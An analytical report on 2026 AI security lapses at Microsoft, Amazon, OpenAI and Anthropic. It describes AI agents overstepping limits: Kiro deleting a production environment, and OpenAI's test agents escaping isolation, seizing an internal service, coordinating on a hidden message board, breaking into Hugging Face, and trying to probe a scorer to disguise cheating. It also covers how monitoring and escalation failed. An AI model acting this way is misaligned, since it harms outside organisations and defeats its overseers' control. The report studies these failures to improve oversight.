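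The fourth progress report, from July 2026, contains the most recent figures. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) says that sign-in checks designed to resist phishing protected 99.97% of the company's user and device pairs. Microsoft had also removed public access from more than 732,000 resources and retired 1.4 million unused applications. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three of the program's objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. It also describes tools that let businesses give AI agents their own identities and limit what the agents can access.

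Microsoft records cybersecurity risks in a central register, and its deputy security chiefs now share responsibility for them. This should make it clearer who is accountable for the risks, but Microsoft did not say whether a deputy can block a product launch.

These figures come from Microsoft and mostly count controls put in place, not incidents prevented. Some of the controls would not have prevented the earlier lapses. Removing public access from storage accounts would not have blocked the AI researchers' link, because their account was already private and the link's token bypassed that setting. The expanded scanner is more relevant to that leak. Better sign-in protection for Microsoft's staff would not have fixed Recall, whose weakness was on the customer's computer.

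### Did its AI products become safer?

The company-wide reports do not answer this. Petri's *Microsoft Reinforces Cybersecurity Commitment in Latest Secure Future Initiative Report* relays a count of 180 cloud and AI vulnerabilities that Microsoft had addressed by April 2025. A high count could mean that Microsoft's products had many flaws, that its staff looked harder for them, or both. The count also combines AI with cloud services, so it is weak evidence about AI products alone.

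Recall offers a more direct comparison, though it is a single product. Turning it off by default was the most dependable improvement, because people who never turn it on have no Recall history for anyone to steal. The filter for sensitive information was less dependable, catching card numbers and similar details only a couple of times when a journalist tried the redesigned preview, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft Recall caught capturing credit card and Social Security numbers*. In April 2025 the University of Pennsylvania's security office still considered Recall's risks unacceptable and urged its administrators to disable it.

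In March 2026 the security researcher Alexander Hagenah reported a way around the new protections. Recall decrypts its data in the enclave but then has to pass it to an ordinary program for display, where malware can copy it. Hagenah wrote that "the vault door is titanium" but the wall beside it is "drywall", according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. Microsoft closed the case on April 3, saying this behavior was within Recall's documented design.

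Both sides have a point. Microsoft had said in 2024 that the display program was outside the enclave and was treated as untrusted. But it had also said that the design restricted malware from using a user's sign-in to gain access, and Hagenah's tool does that. The tool can copy the full history only after the user passes the identity check, so it has to wait for this or trick the user into doing it. According to Windows Central, it can take the most recent captures and delete the whole database without any check. Copying the full history is still harder than in May 2024, when malware could copy one unprotected file at any time.

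GeekWire reported in April 2026 that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run Recall and that Microsoft was said to be rethinking the feature. *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) reports that by October Microsoft was testing Project Pantheon, a memory app that saves only what users select and does not record their screens. Malware could presumably still target what Pantheon stores, but it would find far less there than in Recall.

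## Amazon: coding agents with permission to change live systems

Microsoft's two lapses left stored data open to outsiders, while Amazon's problem was an AI system that could take action. Amazon's engineers use coding agents that can write programs, run commands and change production systems that customers are using. The company has long run production systems, and it says its formal procedure for studying its own failures, called Correction of Error, is more than two decades old. Its recent outages therefore test whether an established safety routine still works when coding agents make some of the changes.

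### The December 2025 interruption

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported in *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) that a tool run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had been down for 13 hours in mid-December. Four unnamed people said the outage happened after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the running software and settings behind the tool. Other unnamed employees said it was the second recent disruption centered on an AI tool, and three of them said the earlier one involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant.

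Amazon published a reply the next day. The company identified the affected tool as Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It blamed user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls".

| | Employees quoted by Rosner-Uddin | Amazon's statements |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 13 hours | "Brief", and limited to one service in one of 39 regions |
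| AI's part | Kiro chose to delete the environment | An AI tool was involved, by coincidence |
| Missing control | A second person's approval, normally required | An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
| Second incident | Also an AWS outage, involving Amazon Q Developer | Also user error, but it did not affect AWS |

Both sides therefore accept that an AI tool was involved and that an access control failed. They disagree mainly about whether AI was part of the cause. Amazon also changed its position on the second incident slightly. It first told the Financial Times that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that it had affected AWS at all "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the incident happened elsewhere in Amazon.

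The newsletter Last Week in AWS accused Amazon of playing down the December event by describing it as affecting one region of 39, when customers in mainland China had lost Cost Explorer. The complaint is fair, but the event was small compared with an unrelated AWS outage in October 2025, which lasted 15 hours and took ChatGPT and other services offline. The most important details, that Kiro chose the deletion and that nobody gave a second approval, come from unnamed employees. Amazon's internal review could settle both points, but outsiders have only the company's short public statements.

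### How an agent gets an engineer's permissions

In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. An engineer can let a coding agent run commands under the engineer's own role. The production system then checks whether that role may delete an environment, but not whether a person or an agent issued the command. Employees told Rosner-Uddin that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions.

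A two-person rule requires a second engineer to approve a change. A company can have its software block any change that lacks the second approval, or it can rely on engineers to follow the rule themselves. The second approach may work well enough with people, who know the rule and have reasons to be nervous about deleting something that customers use, but it does little to restrain an agent whose role already permits the deletion.

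Amazon said that Kiro, by default, asks for authorization before taking any action. But if the request goes to the engineer running the agent, only one person has to approve it, and someone who has approved fifty harmless steps may not read the next one carefully. A senior AWS employee said that the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that nobody was checking each step.

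Suppose a billing page counts yesterday's costs twice, and an engineer working by hand considers rebuilding the whole environment to clear the error. Her role allows this, but her team's rule is to ask a colleague first. The colleague points out that customers would lose the page for hours and suggests deleting the duplicate records instead.

The next time the error occurs, the engineer gives the job to an agent and goes to lunch. Working under her role, the agent finds that a rebuild would clear the error and starts one. The system confirms that her role is allowed to delete the environment and runs the command. Her colleague learns of the change when the page goes down.

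Suppose the company gives the agent a role of its own that can read the system but not change it. The agent can only submit the rebuild as a proposal, and the software will not run it until two engineers approve. The colleague sees the proposal and objects, as before. These limits work even if nobody has told the agent about the rule.

After the December interruption, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the review applies to an agent's access. The wording could also describe a weaker rule than the one in the example. Under that rule, a colleague could approve the engineer's access in the morning and never see the rebuild the agent decides on that afternoon.

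### Was it user error?

Amazon argued that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool or manual action", and a person with the same misconfigured role could also have deleted the environment. But an engineer may hold an overly broad role for years without using the extra permissions, or even knowing about them. An agent searching for any way to finish a task is more likely to find them.

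Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, though it published no figures. Even if agents and people make mistakes at the same rate, a company that uses agents to do ten times as many tasks should expect about ten times as many mistakes. It would need tighter permissions to keep the number of accidents from rising.

Amazon's explanation doesn't clear it of carelessness. A role with "broader permissions than expected" means that Amazon had a standard for what the role should allow, and that an agent was working in production with permissions that exceeded it. That is close to the definition of careless deployment even without the unnamed employees' account, and it fits the definition well if they are right that a second approval was normal. Perrow criticized accident investigations that look no further than the operator. Amazon's public explanation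 looked no further, but the company did change the access rules for everyone as well as train staff.

The case fits less well with the idea that AI teams work outside security governance, because Kiro was an official product operating inside Amazon's permission system. That system treated the agent as if it were the engineer. APRA found a similar problem at Australian financial firms, which had not adjusted their access management to AI agents. When frontier developers give agents live permissions during testing, the same question arises of whether access controls distinguish an agent from the engineer using it.

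### Targets for using AI

Besides the usual production pressure to finish work, Amazon put pressure on its engineers to use a particular kind of tool. In November 2025, a few weeks before the interruption, two senior vice presidents signed a memo that made Kiro the company's recommended AI development tool. The memo also said that Amazon did not plan to support additional third-party AI development tools, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Amazon confirmed that the memo was genuine. It later gave in to employees who wanted OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, Tangermann reports in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*.

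Unnamed employees told Rosner-Uddin that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking adoption closely. By May 2026 some staff were running AI on unnecessary tasks to move up an internal leaderboard, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing" after tokens, the units of text that AI models process. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that Amazon told employees these figures would not affect performance reviews, but several suspected that managers watched them anyway. The Decoder reported that one employee told the Financial Times the tracking created "perverse incentives".

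This could affect safety as well as cost. According to Tom's Hardware, some staff inflated their numbers with MeshClaw, an internal platform for building agents that can start code deployments. An employee who invents work for such an agent gives it extra chances to make a harmful change, with no benefit to the company. None of the reports describes an outage that began this way.

There is also no direct evidence that the adoption target caused the December interruption. Amazon began tracking tokens on leaderboards only in 2026, so the leaderboards can't have been a factor. The November memo came before the interruption, but it was about which tool engineers should use, and nobody has reported that the engineer chose Kiro to satisfy a manager. The target helps explain why many engineers were giving work to agents, but not why the role was too broad.

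Amazon closed the leaderboard, KiroRank, on May 29. A spokesperson described it as an informal tracker built by employees, according to *Amazon Shuts Down AI Leaderboard After Employee ‘Tokenmaxxing’* (2026). Its replacement counts AI-assisted code that engineers release, the Miami Herald reports. That count is harder to inflate with pointless work, but it still rewards releasing code regardless of how carefully anyone reviewed it.

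In October, Amazon went further and revised its guideline for software engineers to say that the outcome matters most, whichever tools they use (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). Amazon still values speed highly. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes an AWS team that took an AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

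### The retail outages of March 2026

On March 5, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers could not check out or see prices, and the tracking site Downdetector received more than 22,000 reports (Fortune, 2026). The outage was one of four high-severity incidents in a week (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*).

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's technology, had signed the Kiro memo with one other person. He asked staff to attend a March 10 meeting about the outages. A briefing note for the meeting, quoted in the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, described a "trend of incidents" in recent months. The factors it listed included "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Fortune (2026), citing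 CNBC, reported that somebody deleted the reference to AI's role before the meeting. They may have done so because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

Amazon replied that only one of the outages reviewed at the meeting had involved an AI tool, and none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that AWS was not involved and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims.

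Treadwell's note covered several months of incidents, while Amazon's reply covered separate outages within one week, so both could be accurate. The note is better evidence than the anonymous interviews about December because a senior executive wrote it for colleagues. But Treadwell did not say which incidents involved AI or how much AI had contributed to them.

The March outages are weak evidence for the lesson about governing agents that Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* draws from them. If Amazon's account is right, the AI tool gave advice and an engineer acted on it, so limiting the tool's permissions would have made no difference. The old wiki page could have misled the engineer without the tool, although an AI summary may make it harder to notice that a page is out of date.

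Job cuts are another possible explanation. Amazon eliminated 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, after cutting about 14,000 in October 2025. Several unnamed engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to handle each day. Amazon disputes that the cuts led to more outages. The company lost experienced staff and increased its use of AI at about the same time, and no published figures separate the two effects.

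### The disputed approval rules

According to the Financial Times, Treadwell wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) presented this as a new rule. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. Treadwell may have been describing an existing rule, or the proposal may never have taken effect.

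Amazon tightened its rules in other ways, according to press accounts of its internal documents. Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the retail site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that a 90-day "code safety reset" covered 335 critical systems and required engineers working on them to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. If the reset applied to every change, whether a person or AI wrote it, Amazon could truthfully deny that it had added a rule specifically for AI.

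A general rule is probably safer, because nobody has to decide how much AI help makes a change "AI-assisted". But it takes up more of the senior engineers' time.

### Did Amazon's habit of reviewing failures carry over?

Amazon clearly kept the habit in one respect. Many companies would have ignored an interruption so small that it prompted no customer inquiries, but Amazon studied it and then changed its access rules.

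The employees said that nobody had required a second approval in either incident. If so, Amazon had a chance to find this gap after the earlier incident, which involved Amazon Q Developer, and had not closed it by December. The interval may have been short, though, and if the first incident happened outside AWS, its lessons may not have reached the AWS team in time. That would be a case of structural secrecy, but only Amazon's internal reviews could confirm it.

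Correction of Error also starts after something has gone wrong. The senior AWS employee called both outages "entirely foreseeable", and an engineer would probably have thought of this if asked beforehand what could happen when an agent has permission to delete a production environment. Treadwell's note suggests that the retail business was still working out its safeguards in March, when its engineers were already using the tools. That doesn't excuse leaving out a second approval that Amazon normally required of people.

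Some Amazon teams have since built stricter limits into their agents. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the Kiro team. The agent has read-only access to AWS accounts, and each of its claims links to the query behind it. In one case it posted a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after a 2:33 a.m. alarm, then left an engineer to decide what to do. Read operations make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, so the team loses little speed by controlling the rest. This is one team's account of its own work, published on the blog of the product it uses, and it doesn't show what permissions agents have elsewhere in Amazon.

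Other projects give agents more freedom. In August, Amazon released Kiro Crew, which lets agents continue jobs such as incident investigation and software migration without active supervision, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026). Spending controls have lagged too. One job using Claude cost $1.8 million, ran 860% over budget and failed, according to internal figures reported in *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026).

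In November, *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) announced that thousands of autonomous agents had written every line of a new product that imitates AWS on a developer's own computer. A mistake there is less dangerous than one in a live system. But if Amazon uses agents on that scale to change live systems, its engineers will have far more proposals to approve, and a second approval will add little protection if nobody has time to read them.

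## OpenAI: warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI, the frontier developer that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. The agents got past the isolation and, between July 11 and 13, 2026, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the agents that did damage at Amazon, they used access that nobody had meant to give them.

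OpenAI employs both security engineers and researchers who study how AI models misbehave. In the six and a half weeks before the break-in, its staff came across forbidden behavior by the agents at least three times. None of these warnings stopped the testing for more than a few days.

### A hacking test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve hidden text as proof. OpenAI uses such tests to find out what a model can do and which safeguards it needs before release. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the test's creators say that some may be impossible. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

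OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone with no way to communicate with the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 went on to join the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They estimate that 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

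The agents' written reasoning shows that most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that their cheating would look legitimate. They could already produce answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had found each one. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents refused to take part, but none alerted a human, according to a letter from Representative Casar's office.

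### The warnings before the break-in

In late May, agents in training runs were leaving one another messages on an internal service that supplied them with software. Some also reached the internet, which they should not have been able to do. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the service for messages and saw instances of the internet access. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom it told or what it did next.

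On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the software service. The next day, a security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents used their control of the service for another week, until their activity overloaded it and it failed late on July 4.

Staff responding to the outage found an unauthorized administrator account and other signs that the service was no longer under OpenAI's control. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and built a replacement. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again a few minutes after midnight UTC on July 8.

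| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this |
| June 26–27 | Took control of an internal service | Traced an alert to the test and let it continue |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service | Repaired it and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Got past the isolation again | No reported response |
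| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | No reported response |
| July 19–20 | Took control of part of OpenAI's research network | Stopped the test and made the connection to Hugging Face |

KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help. After Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, OpenAI, worried as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI learned on July 20 that its agents were involved, when Hugging Face credentials the agents had collected matched the ones Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken. OpenAI told the public the next day.

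OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened, as Forlini (2026) emphasized in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. But OpenAI's security tools had already flagged the same test twice, on June 27 and July 5, and staff investigated both alerts.

OpenAI has not explained the June 27 advice. One plausible reason for it is that a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so staff may be less alarmed by such activity during a test, even if it isn't part of the test. The staff learned where the activity came from by tracing the alert to ExploitGym, but not why agents that should have stayed in their own isolated computers were probing the network around them.

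If that is what happened, it resembles how NASA's engineers came to expect eroded seals. OpenAI describes cheating by models as a long-standing problem in training and testing, and says it has fixed the vast majority of the cases it has seen. People who see many harmless cheats have some reason to assume the next one is harmless too. But no published record shows what the on-call staff thought, and they may have been unfamiliar with the test.

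### What the leaders in July did not know

OpenAI explains the restart mainly by saying that the existence of the message board and the significance of the communication between agents "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents in early July. Someone at the company had seen both the board and the internet access in May, but the people deciding what to do in July did not know this.

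In about two days, OpenAI closed the software flaw, replaced the passwords, told the manufacturer and started again. This is the usual response to an intrusion, and it suits a single flaw. But OpenAI's agents had been finding ways around their restrictions since May, so closing one route was likely to send them looking for another. The repair also erased the messages on the board without changing the model. OpenAI says the agents that built a new board on July 8 came from a model it had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available.

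The case fits structural secrecy well, since nobody appears to have hidden anything. The team that saw the agents in May may have considered their behavior a research problem, while the staff repairing the service in July treated it as a security problem. OpenAI says that such behavior doesn't always fit the traditional categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognizing it can take several specialist teams.

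The technical report gives a reason to doubt this explanation, however. It says the staff who investigated on June 27 linked the activity to a test that was using the service as a message board. If they recognized the message board at the time, the security responders had the information eight days before the leaders needed it. The report's wording could also mean that the staff identified only the test, and that OpenAI added the description of the message board later.

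The other weakness is that the leaders could have seen that something was badly wrong without knowing about the message board. The July responders had found an administrator-level takeover of a service the agents used, and had revoked the agents' credentials in response. This was a strong reason to find out what the agents had been doing before running more of them, even if nobody present had heard about what happened in May.

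OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on how much blame this deserves. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, says they "should have". The stronger wording seems right for the signals on June 27 and July 5. The team that saw the agents in May is harder to judge without knowing how much it saw.

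### Safeguards that customers had and the test did not

OpenAI's products have protections that the ExploitGym agents lacked. Classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, block dangerous hacking requests. The model also has standing instructions to stay within bounds. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, customers can also have a second model review risky actions before the agent takes them.

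OpenAI had good reason to leave the classifiers off, because it could not measure how well a model hacks if the model refused to do it. Stricter standing instructions might also have distorted the result, but they would certainly have made a difference. In experiments after the incident, using ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by up to a factor of 100. OpenAI also ran the reviewing model on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

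The need for a realistic test doesn't excuse the lack of monitoring, since a monitor can raise an alarm without changing what the model does. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which other AI systems check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. Before the incident, this monitoring covered many of the company's largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests.

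OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains this. The company focused on the work it considered most dangerous, where capable models had tools and could reach sensitive systems or networks. A test in an isolated environment presumably looked safer than a coding agent working among the company's own files. Those priorities were reasonable as long as the isolation held, but staff had seen agents get around it in May.

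Cost may also have influenced the choice. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. The older system may have been cheaper, and OpenAI has not said that it left the tests out to save money.

This comes close to careless deployment. Testing a model inside the company counts as deployment, and OpenAI already used monitoring on other internal work. It is unclear whether OpenAI *required* monitoring on comparable systems, because its accounts describe wide coverage but no rule. OpenAI could also argue that a coding agent with access to company files posed a different kind of risk. But the ExploitGym agents had fewer safeguards than any product and were instructed to hack, which is a reason to monitor them more closely.

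In an early letter, Representative Casar's office cited reports that OpenAI runs models under evaluation on a separate system that it does not monitor by default, and asked whether this was accurate. OpenAI's August statements don't describe a separate system, but they confirm that OpenAI did not monitor some tests.

OpenAI had handled a similar problem much better when it was monitoring the model involved. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of another internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use, staff noticed unwanted behavior that earlier tests had missed. They paused access, designed new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access, still under monitoring. This is OpenAI's own description of a success, but it shows that the company already knew how to pause a model and learn why it had misbehaved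 before restarting it.

### Would the new monitoring have prevented the break-in?

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to stop the test.

The estimate is made in hindsight. When OpenAI's investigators reviewed the records, they knew what had happened and deliberately made their monitors better at finding that kind of behavior. It is unclear how many of those improvements are in the system behind the estimate. A monitor can perform well on an incident its designers have studied and still miss the next one, especially if the agents behave differently. OpenAI also hasn't said how many false alarms the system would have raised over the same period, which affects how seriously busy staff would have taken a real alarm.

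An even larger assumption is that the security team would have acted on an extra alert. OpenAI had an alert about this test on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, and the staff who investigated let the test continue. Another alert on July 9 or 10 would have helped only if staff had responded differently. They might have, because a monitor that reads agents' reasoning can show what they are trying to do, whereas a network alert shows only that something odd is happening. Several agents wrote plainly that they were attacking an outside company and probably had no permission to.

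*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) later reported further gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, but it covered only the systems as they stood on or before July 21.

### What the reforms suggest was missing

OpenAI's technical report includes plans for better isolation, monitoring and training. Its plans for incident response reveal the most about the organization, because they describe decisions staff had to make in June and July without clear rules.

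| Reform | Status in August 2026 | Related problem before the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers that say which behavior staff must escalate, and how urgently | In development | On-call staff let the test continue on June 27 |
| A list of teams that must take part in a response | Planned | Leaders in July lacked what another team had seen in May |
| Settled decision rights to pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart | Planned | OpenAI has not said who approved the July 7 restart |
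| A 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm before pausing | In use | Staff investigated two alerts without a lasting pause |
| A tool to find and halt tests of a given type | In development | On July 19, staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert |

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan before these changes, and it describes several of them as making the plan more specific. The five and a half hours on July 19 included time to investigate, so a better tool might have saved only some of those hours.

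OpenAI had other motives for some of the changes. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company had also found that an unreleased model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The new isolation and monitoring requirements are therefore weaker evidence of past failures. The incident-response changes are more clearly tied to the incident, because OpenAI says weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to it.

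The 30-minute rule is the biggest change to how staff make decisions. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June 27 test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, whereas the new rule would require staff to justify continuing. NASA also normally placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed, but reversed it before the *Challenger* launch.

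The rule's effect depends largely on what counts as a false alarm. The June 27 alert was accurate, since the agents were doing what the tool reported, but someone could still have dismissed it because the activity came from an approved hacking test. The rule also applies only to alerts from the new monitoring system, and the June alert came from an ordinary security tool. OpenAI's planned escalation triggers cover security signals too, so they should close this gap if the company finishes them.

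The wording also leaves room for judgment. OpenAI "expects" the teams to pause, and staff who receive the most severe alerts have "the option" to end an experiment. OpenAI is working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds. An automatic stop would help with an alert that arrives overnight, but in June and early July people did respond, and their decisions let the test continue or restart.

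### Who has checked OpenAI's account?

Almost everything public about who knew what at OpenAI comes from OpenAI. The company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, and the investigation also involved lawyers. A company facing official inquiries has an interest in saying that its leaders did not understand the warnings. But OpenAI also disclosed the May observation and the June 27 advice, the most damaging facts in the account, which an outsider would have had trouble discovering.

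Wijk and colleagues could not check this part. OpenAI set the period they examined, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with them on seven questions about what the agents did and why. Their review did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned reforms. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

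The researchers' figures on scale are good evidence but not exact. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied on AI agents to read most of them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers spot-checked the agents' work, found errors and warned that they had probably missed others. They also acknowledged that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stand by their conclusions.

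Some evidence suggests that more happened than OpenAI described in August. A September letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites researchers who found agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's on an outside website, where they had communicated for weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI faces US Senate probe into Hugging Face hack* cites a Reuters report that agents had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other sites in this way. If OpenAI did not know about those sites in August, its estimate of what current monitoring would have caught may be based on an incomplete record.

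Several officials have opened inquiries:

- On July 31, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked for a briefing, concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and stop the activity as it happened.
- In September, Senator Josh Hawley began a Senate subcommittee investigation, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) was first to report. Hawley accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of its technical report, according to CyberScoop.
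- California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also opened an investigation, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico story.

California law did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Under SB 53, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. According to Mission Local, an official from that office told a hearing in August that this incident "did not meet the threshold". So the public knows about the late-May observation and the June 27 alert mainly because OpenAI chose to publish them.

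### Ownership, governance or speed?

The evidence for diffuse ownership is more direct here than in any of the earlier AI cases. OpenAI admits that weaknesses in escalation contributed, and it is now writing down which teams must respond and who may stop or restart a test. The researchers who ran the tests, the alignment teams who study misbehavior, and the security staff who handled the alerts could each plausibly have been responsible for the problem. OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff and a board committee on safety and security. Both have since overseen the reforms, but OpenAI has not said whether either heard about the agents before July 20.

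The evidence still does not show that each group thought another was responsible. OpenAI's account also fits a simpler failure, in which everybody knew the on-call staff were in charge and the on-call staff made a bad decision. The missing history in July supports the ownership explanation better, because one part of the company acted without information that another part had.

The idea that AI teams work outside security governance is only partly true in this case. OpenAI's security tools covered the research environment and raised alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19, and security staff investigated each time. The company says it had tested the isolated environment beforehand. But the ExploitGym tests lacked the monitoring designed for misbehaving models.

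Novelty is a better excuse for OpenAI than for most of the organizations in the earlier cases. The agents used previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. No existing standard covered how to contain a thousand cooperating agents. But novelty excuses the first escape much more than the later ones, because by July 7 OpenAI's staff had already seen agents communicate, reach the internet and take over a service.

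There is very little evidence about whether OpenAI's staff were under time pressure. The service failed late on July 4 and the tests were running again on July 7, which is quick for a company that had just found an unauthorized administrator in its research systems. Representative Casar's office stressed that OpenAI had continued its evaluations after both alerts. Hawley called the decision to continue testing reckless and gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and provide records, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Neither Casar's office nor Hawley has cited a deadline that staff were trying to meet.

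The known facts don't clearly point to a deadline either. The main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so it had no launch date. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model, and its tests may have been more urgent, but OpenAI has not connected them to a release schedule. Frontier developers compete on speed, so production pressure is a plausible background factor, and a general wish to get researchers back to work might not have left a record of a deadline.

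It is also possible that nobody decided to hurry. Engineers who repair a broken service normally turn it back on, and the people waiting for it normally resume their work. If so, the restart on July 7 could have happened without any pressure, as long as no rule required somebody to approve it. The records Hawley requested could show whether anyone decided to hurry, if they include the messages in which staff agreed to resume testing.

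## Anthropic, Meta and Google: lapses at other frontier developers

Within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In October, Google described a different kind of error, in how it had trained a model. The missing controls differed from company to company.

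### Anthropic searches its test records

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching its records of past cybersecurity tests for signs that a model had reached the internet. Staff found some the same day and stopped all such tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organizations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

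The incidents all involved test environments from Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models for AI developers. The model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines had an open connection because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. In the most serious incident, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data. In another, 15 real systems installed harmful software that Claude had published.

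The most basic missing control was a check before the test of whether the machines could reach the internet. Nobody monitored the runs as they happened or specified in the prompts which systems were off limits. Anthropic accepts that such measures could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The models also ran without the classifiers that protect the public versions, as they did at OpenAI.

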